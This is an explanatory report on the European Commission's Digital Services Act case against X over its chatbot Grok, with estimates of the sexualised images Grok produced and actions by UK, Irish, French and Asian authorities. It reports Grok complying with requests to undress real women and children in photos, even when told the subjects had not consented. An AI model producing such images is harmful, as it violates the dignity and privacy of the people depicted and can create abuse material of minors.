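# The EU's Digital Services Act case against X over Grok's sexual deepfakes

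## What did Grok do on X, and how large was the harm?

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, makes Grok and has owned X since March 2025; xAI is now part of SpaceX. On 26 January, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms and places the heaviest ones on the largest platforms. X is a "very large online platform", one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it must assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content.

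A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or intimate picture of a real person, genuine or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual depictions of children that the law prohibits. Legal definitions vary by country, and some sexualised images of children do not meet all of them.

In January 2026 there were several ways to get an image out of Grok, and X restricted them at different times:

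- The @Grok account on X. A user mentions @Grok in a reply under somebody's photo and types a request, and the account posts the altered picture in the same thread, where anyone can see it.
- X's own interface, which had an "Edit image" button and a chat window for Grok.
- Standalone Grok, the website and app that work outside X. Its image and video generator is Grok Imagine, and the results stay private unless the user shares them.

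Most of the measurements below concern the @Grok account, because its output was public and researchers could collect it.

### From the first cases to the surge

Users were already getting Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie in May 2025. In August xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to standalone Grok that made adult content, including full nudity, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a Paris nonprofit. Civil society and child safety groups wrote to warn about what would follow. One signatory, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog The Midas Project, recalled the warning in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026): xAI's image generator was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". (Nudification is the use of AI to alter a photograph so that the person in it appears undressed.)

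Musk announced image editing on X on 24 December, according to Harrison Dupré's (2026) chronology in *Live Coverage*, for the news site Futurism, though other accounts date the feature to 29 December. It worked on other people's pictures without their permission or knowledge. Requests to undress women spread over the following days, and on 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times.

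Julie Yukari's case shows how the public replies worked. Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed the bot would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. Reuters reported that when she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit ones.

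Her experience fits the general pattern of use. For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the affair, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. Of all the posts, whatever they requested, about 95% were replies to other posts, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. So the typical altered picture appeared under the victim's own post, at a stranger's request. AI Forensics stressed that plain, direct prompts were enough to produce such pictures.

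xAI answered press questions with "Legacy Media Lies", and Musk posted laughing emojis on 2 January. The Grok account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two young girls, and DW quoted another of its posts admitting "lapses in safeguards", but these posts were chatbot output, not company statements. X's safety team gave the first official response on 3 January and put the responsibility on users. It said that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts behind it and works with law enforcement, and that people who prompt Grok for illegal content face the same consequences as people who upload it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that the response included no apology and no fix. Three days later, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

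### The restrictions, and the tests that followed

On 9 January (8 January according to the New York Times), X limited the @Grok account's image replies to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people, and non-paying users could still use the "Edit image" button and standalone Grok. According to AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

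On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", adding, "Literally zero." Later that day X announced stronger restrictions, quoted at length in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users. It also promised a location-based block on image generation through the Grok account and "Grok in X" in "those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Neither measure covered standalone Grok.

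The safeguards had a real effect on the public @Grok account. AI Forensics found that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in late December to under 10% on 13 and 14 January. Part of that two-day period came before the announcement, so X had probably begun filtering earlier, although the paywall may also have changed who was requesting images. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored bikini requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

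The block had little effect elsewhere. Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge all found standalone Grok still making photorealistic nudes of real people on 15 January, according to Harrison Dupré. Diciu reported for LBC that Guardian journalists used the app to turn photos of fully clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis, then posted the result on X and saw no sign of moderation.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the most systematic test, in which nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. In a second round on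 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%). The drop might reflect a change at xAI, but with so few prompts it could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or near-identical requests every time, which makes it hard to argue that the safeguard was technically infeasible. The test did not include requests for full nudity or sex acts.

In a later Verge test, Grok readily undressed a male reporter in his own photos for free in the app, in the chat window on X and on a website that required no account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. By 19 March xAI had put Grok Imagine behind a subscription on the standalone site and app as well. In June Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes. Whether the safeguards are adequate is still disputed. Two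 US attorneys general sued on 23 November over the design choices behind Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

### Counting the images

The two large estimates start from almost the same pool of images. Conger and colleagues took their 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of them, posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million over nine days. They call the figure conservative.

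The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.62 million that Grok posted on X over the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. (Musk has sued the Center over earlier research on X, unsuccessfully so far.) It classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all the images gives the published estimate of 3,002,712.

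The Center's estimate of 3 million is higher than The New York Times's 1.8 million mainly because the Center included men and children, while the newspaper counted only women. The Center's figure for women alone was close to the newspaper's, at almost two million according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Center's longer period explains very little of the gap, since the two extra days added only some 200,000 images. Sampling error explains even less, because with 20,000 random draws the 65% is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images.

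The remaining uncertainty comes from the definitions and the software used to classify images. The Center called an image sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so a fairly ordinary swimsuit picture could count. In its table, the Center describes its counts as "AI-assisted", while a spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed". These descriptions can both be true if people checked the software's labels. If the software was biased towards overcounting or undercounting, a larger sample would not correct the error.

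A smaller count agrees fairly well with the New York Times and Center totals, given that it covered a single day and used a different definition. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored the @Grok account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times total works out at about 8,300 an hour and the Center's at about 11,400.

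Reuters' early tally was much smaller. Its reporters found 102 attempts to get Grok to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. At the New York Times' average rate, Grok would have produced about 1,400 sexualised images in ten minutes, so the reporters almost certainly saw only a fraction of the traffic. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale. Most of the requests it tallied had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so anyone who collected posts days later would have missed such material.

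None of the totals is a count of non-consensual intimate images. The Center saw neither the prompts nor the original photos, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a real photo or invented the scene, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person had agreed. The Guardian reported that a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin sampled roughly 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. A large share of the millions of images was therefore probably non-consensual, but the sample is too small to estimate how many of the 3 million were violations. The totals also exclude images people made privately on standalone Grok, where the content was more explicit. The number of people depicted is unknown.

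Even at the low end of the estimates, the scale was unprecedented. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023. By the newspaper's estimate, Grok posted more than four times that many sexualised images on an average day, although these were pictures rather than videos.

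### The images of children

The figures for children are much less certain than those for adults. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages in 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That 2% covers people in any clothing and includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. It is easy to misread because news reports often repeated it next to the finding that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked this group by hand and found 30 images (0.15% of the sample) of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes.

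The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000, or 0.5%, and applied that rate to 4.6 million images to estimate a total of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and ten misjudged ages would change the estimate by another 2,300. Bouchaud's rate of 0.15% would give about 7,000, though that study used a narrower criterion and mostly covered days before the surge. It is safe to say there were thousands of images, but the data are not precise enough to support the exact figure of 23,338.

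Classifying an image as one that "appears to show a child" is not a legal finding that it is CSAM. A model or a human reviewer estimates age from a face and body that Grok may have altered, but a court might need to know the identity and age of the person in the original photo. The content also matters, since an image of a child in a bikini may not meet a given country's definition. The Independent notes that the Center's researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so their count cannot measure it. Bouchaud expressly disclaims any legal assessment, and Computer Weekly wrote of images that "may amount to" child sexual abuse material.

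Some of the evidence is clear-cut. Under one post, a teenager had asked Grok for a harmless costume picture of herself, and other users then asked for her in a bikini and finally in an explicitly sexual scene. Bouchaud found that Grok produced every image they asked for. Musk's denial of 14 January concerned "naked" images, so the bikini pictures that make up much of the Center's examples do not contradict it. Material from standalone Grok is harder to reconcile with the denial. A week earlier, Wired had reported AI Forensics' analysis of about 800 recovered items, almost 10% of which appeared to show very young, photorealistic people in sexual activity. AI Forensics sent content with suspected minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French body that reports CSAM to platforms.

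X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29 of the Center's 101 images of children were still publicly available on X (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*). Even after X removed a post, the image could remain accessible to anyone with its direct web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

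## What is the European Commission investigating, and how far has it got?

The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform before launching Grok's features, and whether X then did enough to reduce those risks. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began, the case was still open. The Commission had not yet issued preliminary findings, its written provisional view that a platform has broken the DSA.

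### The duties at issue

Article 34 of the DSA, in the text from the Council of the EU (2022), obliges very large online platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks. These can come from the design of the service, from its related systems or from the way people use it. Platforms must do this at least once a year. They must also do it before they deploy any function that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks, which is the ad hoc risk assessment. The article lists four groups of risk:

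- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy and the rights of the child
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Grok's images are relevant to all of these except elections and public security. A platform has to consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommender systems, content moderation and terms of use affect that risk. It must also consider how fast and widely illegal content could spread, which should have been an obvious concern with a chatbot that posts altered photos in public threads.

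Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, so a single illegal image on a platform doesn't by itself prove a breach. Suggested measures include redesigning features, testing algorithms, handling reports of cyber violence faster and labelling realistic deepfakes. Platforms must also consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

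Under Article 42, platforms must send the results of their risk assessments to the Commission and the national regulator "without undue delay upon completion". (The Commission's press release on Grok cites Article 42(2) for this. In the adopted text the duty is in Article 42(4), and the second paragraph is mostly about content moderation staff.)

The investigation concerns X's risk management, so the Commission will not rule on individual images. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, took the same view of systemic risk in its first annual report, stressing platform design and large-scale effects over single pieces of content (Pingen, 2025, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission therefore needs to show that the risk was serious and that X assessed it badly or did too little about it. It can do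 this without settling exactly how many sexualised images Grok made or how many were illegal. A decision against X would not in itself compensate anyone whose picture Grok altered.

The narrowest question is whether X completed an ad hoc assessment before launching the image features and sent it to the Commission. It should be easy to establish whether that assessment exists. X could still argue that it wasn't required to do one, because Article 34 gives no test for a "critical impact". X has also added Grok to the platform in stages since 2024, so the Commission has to decide which launches triggered the duty. The strongest candidate seems to be the feature for editing other people's photos, introduced in late December 2025. The legal test is what was likely before the launch, and the evidence on that is bad for X because users had been getting Grok to undress women since May 2025 and child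 safety groups had warned about it.

### From the first questions to formal proceedings

On 19 September 2025, before the surge of images, the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about antisemitic posts by the @Grok account, according to the press release reproduced by IT-Online.

On 5 January 2026 the Commission called the images of undressed women and children unlawful and appalling. Three days later it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, as reported in GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. This extended a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the reason was that "we have doubts about your compliance", but that the order did not open a new formal investigation. A platform that disobeys such an order risks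 a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover.

X announced its stronger restrictions on 14 January, but an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two strands:

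- A new investigation into Grok's deployment on X. It covers the spread of illegal content, including manipulated sexual images and possible CSAM, as well as gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. It also covers the missing or inadequate ad hoc assessment that the Commission suspects.
- An extension of a case that the Commission opened against X in December 2023. This strand concerns the recommender system, the software that chooses which posts users see. X had just announced that it was switching to one based on Grok.

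The recommender doesn't make images, so the second strand could succeed or fail independently of the deepfake strand. The two overlap where the recommender helps illegal images spread. X had published the source code of its new recommender on 20 January, and PPC Land reported that it relied on machine learning predictions instead of hand-built features.

The press release used fairly strong language for an opening document, saying the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the investigation would determine whether X had treated Europeans' rights "as collateral damage of its service". But the Commission still has to prove its case, and the release said that opening proceedings does not prejudge the outcome.

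By opening the investigation, the Commission also took over national regulators' DSA powers to act on the suspected infringements. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, remains associated with the investigation because X has its EU establishment in Ireland. Authorities could still pursue X under other laws, as those in Ireland and France did.

People can still complain to their national regulator about a breach of the DSA, and the Commission may use the complaints as evidence. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators among the material it used to reach its findings on Facebook and Instagram.

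### What the Commission can do next

The Commission can demand relevant information from X and any other business that may have it, which would include xAI even if the Commission treated it as a separate company. It can also interview people who consent, inspect premises, copy records, and require X to explain its algorithms. It can fine those who give misleading answers or refuse an inspection up to 1% of their annual income or worldwide turnover.

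In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures, temporary obligations that apply during the investigation. To do this, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to the platform's users. When it opened the Grok case, the Commission said it might do this "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". X's January restrictions probably made such an order harder to justify, because they sharply cut the number of sexualised images from the public @Grok account. The case for urgency would be stronger for the Grok functions inside X that still undressed people in images after the restrictions.

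If the evidence points to a breach, the Commission must send X preliminary findings explaining what it thinks X should change before it can adopt a decision. X can then examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the European Board for Digital Services gives its view.

X could also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, they become legally binding and the case closes without a fine. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, compares this to a settlement. The Commission can reopen the case if X breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially or if X supplied misleading information.

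On 5 December 2025, the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok over its advertising repository, a public database of the ads on its platform. The same day, it fined X, partly for defects in X's own repository. A platform's willingness to negotiate can therefore make a large difference to the outcome, even when the problem is similar.

Without a settlement, the Commission either closes the case or adopts a non-compliance decision, which orders X to fix the problem within a set period. For breaches of the risk duties, X would also have to draw up an action plan and commit to an independent audit of it. If X still failed to comply, the Commission could impose periodic penalty payments. It could seek a temporary suspension of the service only as a last resort, and Peers says the threshold for a ban is very high.

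A fine can reach 6% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. To impose one, the Commission must find that X broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the gravity, duration and recurrence of the infringement.

The maximum fine for X is unclear because Article 74 refers only to the turnover of "the provider", which leaves open whose turnover counts. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) applied the 6% to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would give a maximum fine of about $11.2 billion.

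The maximum fine depends on whether the Commission counts the turnover of the company that runs X, of xAI, or of the whole SpaceX group. Every €1 billion of turnover adds €60 million to the maximum. In its press release, the Commission describes Grok as a tool "developed by the provider of X". This might mean that it already treats X and xAI as one provider, though the wording comes from a background note, which is weak evidence of a legal position. The maximum also depends on the date of the decision, since a decision in 2027 would use turnover from the 2026 financial year.

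X could challenge any fine before the EU courts, as it has done with its first one.

### Where the case stands

In an essay published on 3 December 2026, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treats the outcome as undecided. The DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to finish. The most useful comparison is with other cases, especially those about risk assessment and mitigation:

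| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency and deceptive design | December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | about 31 months |
| TikTok, "For You" feed | by December 2025 | 6 November 2026 | at least 11 months |
| X, Grok | 26 January 2026 | none by 3 December 2026 | over 10 months so far |

The first row is a poor comparison for the Grok case, which looks slow beside it, because those findings concerned things that officials could largely check from the outside, such as the blue checkmark and the advertising repository. Even so, X's fine came almost 17 months after the preliminary findings, according to the dates in SHMA's *EU Digital Services Act*, a guide for businesses. Other parts of the same case, on illegal content and recommender systems, were still open when the Commission extended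 it in January 2026, 25 months after it began.

The Meta case is legally closer because it also concerns Articles 34 and 35. The Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the likelihood and severity of scam advertising, including ads that used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures. It also provisionally found that Meta's safeguards were weak, although the risk had stayed largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. Meta can still contest these findings.

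If the Commission holds X to the same standard, X looks exposed. Meta at least identified the risk in its reports, whereas X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok, as Vergnolle found. (Whether they had to is a separate dispute.)

The TikTok findings also cover both risk assessment and mitigation. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending content similar to what people have already engaged with, for example about sadness or body image. To make this case, the Commission had to link the feed's design to gradual effects on mental health. The harm from Grok was more direct, and much of it happened in public.

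Ten months without findings is not unusual for a case about systemic risk and doesn't show that the investigation is failing. It is harder to reconcile with the Commission's promise to investigate "as a matter of priority", particularly on the narrow question of the ad hoc assessment. If the Grok case moves at the same pace as the Meta case, preliminary findings would arrive around August 2028.

The order to preserve Grok documents expires at the end of December 2026 unless the Commission extends it again. Article 34 separately requires X to keep documents supporting its risk assessments for at least three years. But if X never assessed Grok's risks, that duty would preserve very little about Grok, and the internal messages and design records that the order covers would matter more.

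### The €120 million fine and Washington's objections

The €120 million fine that X received on 5 December 2025 came before the surge of sexualised images and is unrelated to them, although news reports sometimes mention it alongside the Grok investigation. The fine, the first under the DSA, covered three infringements: a misleading blue checkmark that users could buy without meaningful identity checks, an inadequate advertising repository, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. For a company with turnover of €2 billion, €120 million would be the legal maximum.

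Two days after the fine, X closed the Commission's advertising account, and X's head of product accused the Commission of exploiting a flaw in the company's ad tool. But X later proposed corrective measures, which the EU accepted on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) also reported the approval. The plan addresses the earlier infringements and does not affect the Grok case. But it suggests that X will make changes under pressure from the Commission, so commitments on Grok are possible.

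X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to intervene on their side (AFP, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*, 2026). Its main objection is about jurisdiction. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a senior department official who accused the Commission of trying to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction".

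If the court accepted that argument, the ruling would also threaten the Grok case and much of the EU's enforcement against American platforms. But the argument looks weak for X, which has an establishment in Ireland and a very large user base in the EU. SHMA notes that a significant number of users in a member state, or activity aimed at one, can be enough to bring a service under the DSA.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on "all American tech platforms and the American people", and the US ambassador to the EU called it excessive. US officials have also described the DSA as online censorship, and the Trump administration barred five European officials from entering the country. By Peers's count, nearly half of the companies with designated platforms or search engines are non-American, so it is hard to argue that the law singles out American companies.

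The censorship objection is weak against the €120 million fine, which concerned verification, advertising records and data access. It is stronger against the risk duties, because a platform may reduce its risks by restricting what people can post or generate. But sexual deepfakes are an awkward example for critics of the DSA. Vergnolle argues that the illegality of child sexual abuse material is "least in doubt", so failing to enforce the law here would raise doubts about enforcement in harder areas such as disinformation.

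X publicly defended itself in January by saying that it punishes users who prompt Grok for illegal content. This doesn't answer the Commission's main question, because Article 34 explicitly covers risks that stem "from the use made of their services". X therefore had to plan for misuse by its users as well as for faults in Grok.

The Commission says it will not back down. Regnier said the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens. He said the Commission had plenty of evidence for the fine, but that the decision was up to the court. Asked about trade talks with Washington, he said that "nothing will change because of a DSA case".

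Vergnolle describes the American pressure to scale back enforcement as intense. This pressure could be slowing the Grok investigation, but there is no direct evidence of that. It has not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies, since the Commission issued its findings against Meta ten weeks after the Justice Department's intervention.

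## What did other authorities do, and under which laws?

Several authorities acted before the Commission, but the quickest measures were temporary. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, 16 days before the Commission opened its case, and restored access on 1 February. Investigations have taken much longer. Canada's privacy commissioner found a breach of the law in June, but the UK's online safety case is still open, and investigating judges took over the French criminal case in May.

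The laws also differ in what they cover. The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers images that other people can see, so it largely doesn't cover images people make privately on standalone Grok. Data protection law applies as soon as a company's software processes a photo of a real person. The US lawsuits are mostly about how xAI designed and marketed Grok.

### Online safety law

The Online Safety Act requires online services to protect UK users from illegal content, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces it. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. According to Ofcom (2026), X had to assess the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, and update that assessment before any significant change to its service. This duty resembles the DSA's ad hoc risk assessment, but "significant change" looks like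 a lower threshold than the DSA's "critical impact". X also had to take appropriate steps to keep non-consensual intimate images and CSAM away from UK users, and to remove illegal content quickly once it knew about it.

Ofcom can demand information, order a company to fix a breach and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, compared with a maximum of 6% of turnover under the DSA. For the most serious continuing breaches, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said on 9 January that all options were on the table, but Ofcom later said that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely.

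On 3 February, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". The Act regulates services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside it entirely if all of the following are true:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users.
- The chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers.
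- It cannot generate pornographic content.

Much of a chatbot's output is outside the Act, even if the chatbot itself is covered. Images it makes without searching the internet are generally covered only if they are pornographic or if people can share them with the chatbot's other users. For pornography, the relevant duty is to keep children from seeing it.

If someone uses standalone Grok to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the result private, the UK's Online Safety Act might require xAI to check that the user is an adult, but that duty would not depend on whether the colleague consented. If the user posts the picture on X, X's duties about illegal content apply. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over the public images, but not xAI over making similar ones in private.

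Ofcom considered investigating whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. It had already fined an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks. But these checks would not stop adults from making non-consensual images of other adults, so even a successful case would leave most of the problem unsolved.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the duties about illegal content, according to its case page on X's provider, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that, under specific conditions, people could still open age-restricted pornography from accounts that didn't have a verified adult user. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the duties to protect children without making a finding on them. It said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. The core of the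 deepfake case therefore remains, and the narrower scope might speed it up.

Ofcom promised a further update before the end of 2026 but had not published one by 2 December. It also had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, the rough equivalent of the Commission's preliminary findings. So after almost eleven months, Ofcom was at about the same stage as the Commission.

The UK has changed its criminal law on intimate images. Sharing such an image without consent, or threatening to, was already an offence, including when AI had made it. Since 6 February it has also been an offence to create one or ask for one to be created. Asking Grok for such an image can therefore be a crime even if nobody else sees the result. But the new offence doesn't by itself bring more chatbots under Ofcom's supervision.

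In January the government also announced plans to ban nudification apps. On 9 September Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes on their platforms. Those measures again concern distribution. The government and Parliament decide whether to extend Ofcom's powers over chatbots. In December 2025, before the surge of images, the technology secretary told MPs that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots.

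### Data protection law

A photo of an identifiable person is personal data. Uploading it, altering it and generating a new picture from it all count as processing, whether or not anyone publishes the result. Data protection law can therefore apply to standalone Grok as well as to X. It can also apply to how a company developed its model, if the training data included personal data.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February, covering the development and deployment of Grok. It is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

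Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced its own inquiry in February. It is examining X's compliance with four articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law:

- Article 5 sets the basic principles, such as fairness and transparency.
- Article 6 requires a legal basis for processing personal data.
- Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a product's design and default settings.
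- Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk.

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, X may have to produce a data protection impact assessment from before the launch, in addition to the risk assessment the Commission wants under the DSA. If X launched photo editing with neither assessment, it could face fines under both laws. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Articles 5 and 6, and up to 2% for breaches of Articles 25 and 35. The Irish regulator can also order a company to change how it processes data or to stop processing it.

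The GDPR exempts people's purely personal or household activities, but under its recitals the exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for them. This weakens any argument X might make that the user who writes the prompt, not the company, decides what happens to a photo. If Grok invents a person from scratch, the picture may contain no personal data, so data protection law may not cover it even if it is illegal as CSAM.

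Neither the British nor the Irish regulator has reported a decision, but Canada's Privacy Commissioner found on 11 June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. The Commissioner cannot impose a fine under the federal privacy law, so the finding may be more useful as a precedent for other regulators than as a penalty.

### Criminal law

French prosecutors could act quickly because they were already investigating X over alleged manipulation of algorithms and fraudulent data extraction. On 2 January, after ministers and two members of parliament had reported Grok's sexual deepfakes, the Paris prosecutor's office added them to that case. Distributing such deepfakes carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's Hungarian report *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

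French police and Europol searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the case by then also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and the alleged promotion of far-right content. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend. The prosecutor's office said absences would not stop the investigation.

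On 7 May the office announced that investigating judges would take over. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In France, judges place a suspect under formal investigation when they see serious or consistent evidence against them, but can still decide against a trial. If a suspect doesn't answer the judges' summons, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect. So Musk can delay the process by staying away but probably can't block it.

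The judges do not seem to have placed Musk under formal investigation by late August. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reported that the head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for this, this time in a book due out on 2 September. The case covers many allegations, so a formal investigation of Musk would not necessarily be about the deepfakes.

In Ireland, police were investigating 200 reports of Grok-generated images by 14 January and 244 by 3 March. About half of the 244 concerned suspected CSAM. Suspects could be charged under laws on harmful communications, offences against the person and child pornography. The police's cybercrime bureau also confirmed an investigation into Grok itself. Criminal law can punish individual users, which the DSA cannot do, but investigating hundreds of separate reports is slower than changing the product.

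### Blocking

Three countries in Southeast Asia cut off access to Grok within a week of each other:

| Country | Blocked | Restored | Days | What came before the restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 | X had announced wider restrictions on 14 January |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 | X said it had added safety measures |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 | xAI promised to remove specific tools over child safety concerns |

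Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Philippine authorities relied on the country's 2009 law against child pornography and its 2012 cybercrime law. They lifted their block in coordination with the national privacy and cybercrime agencies.

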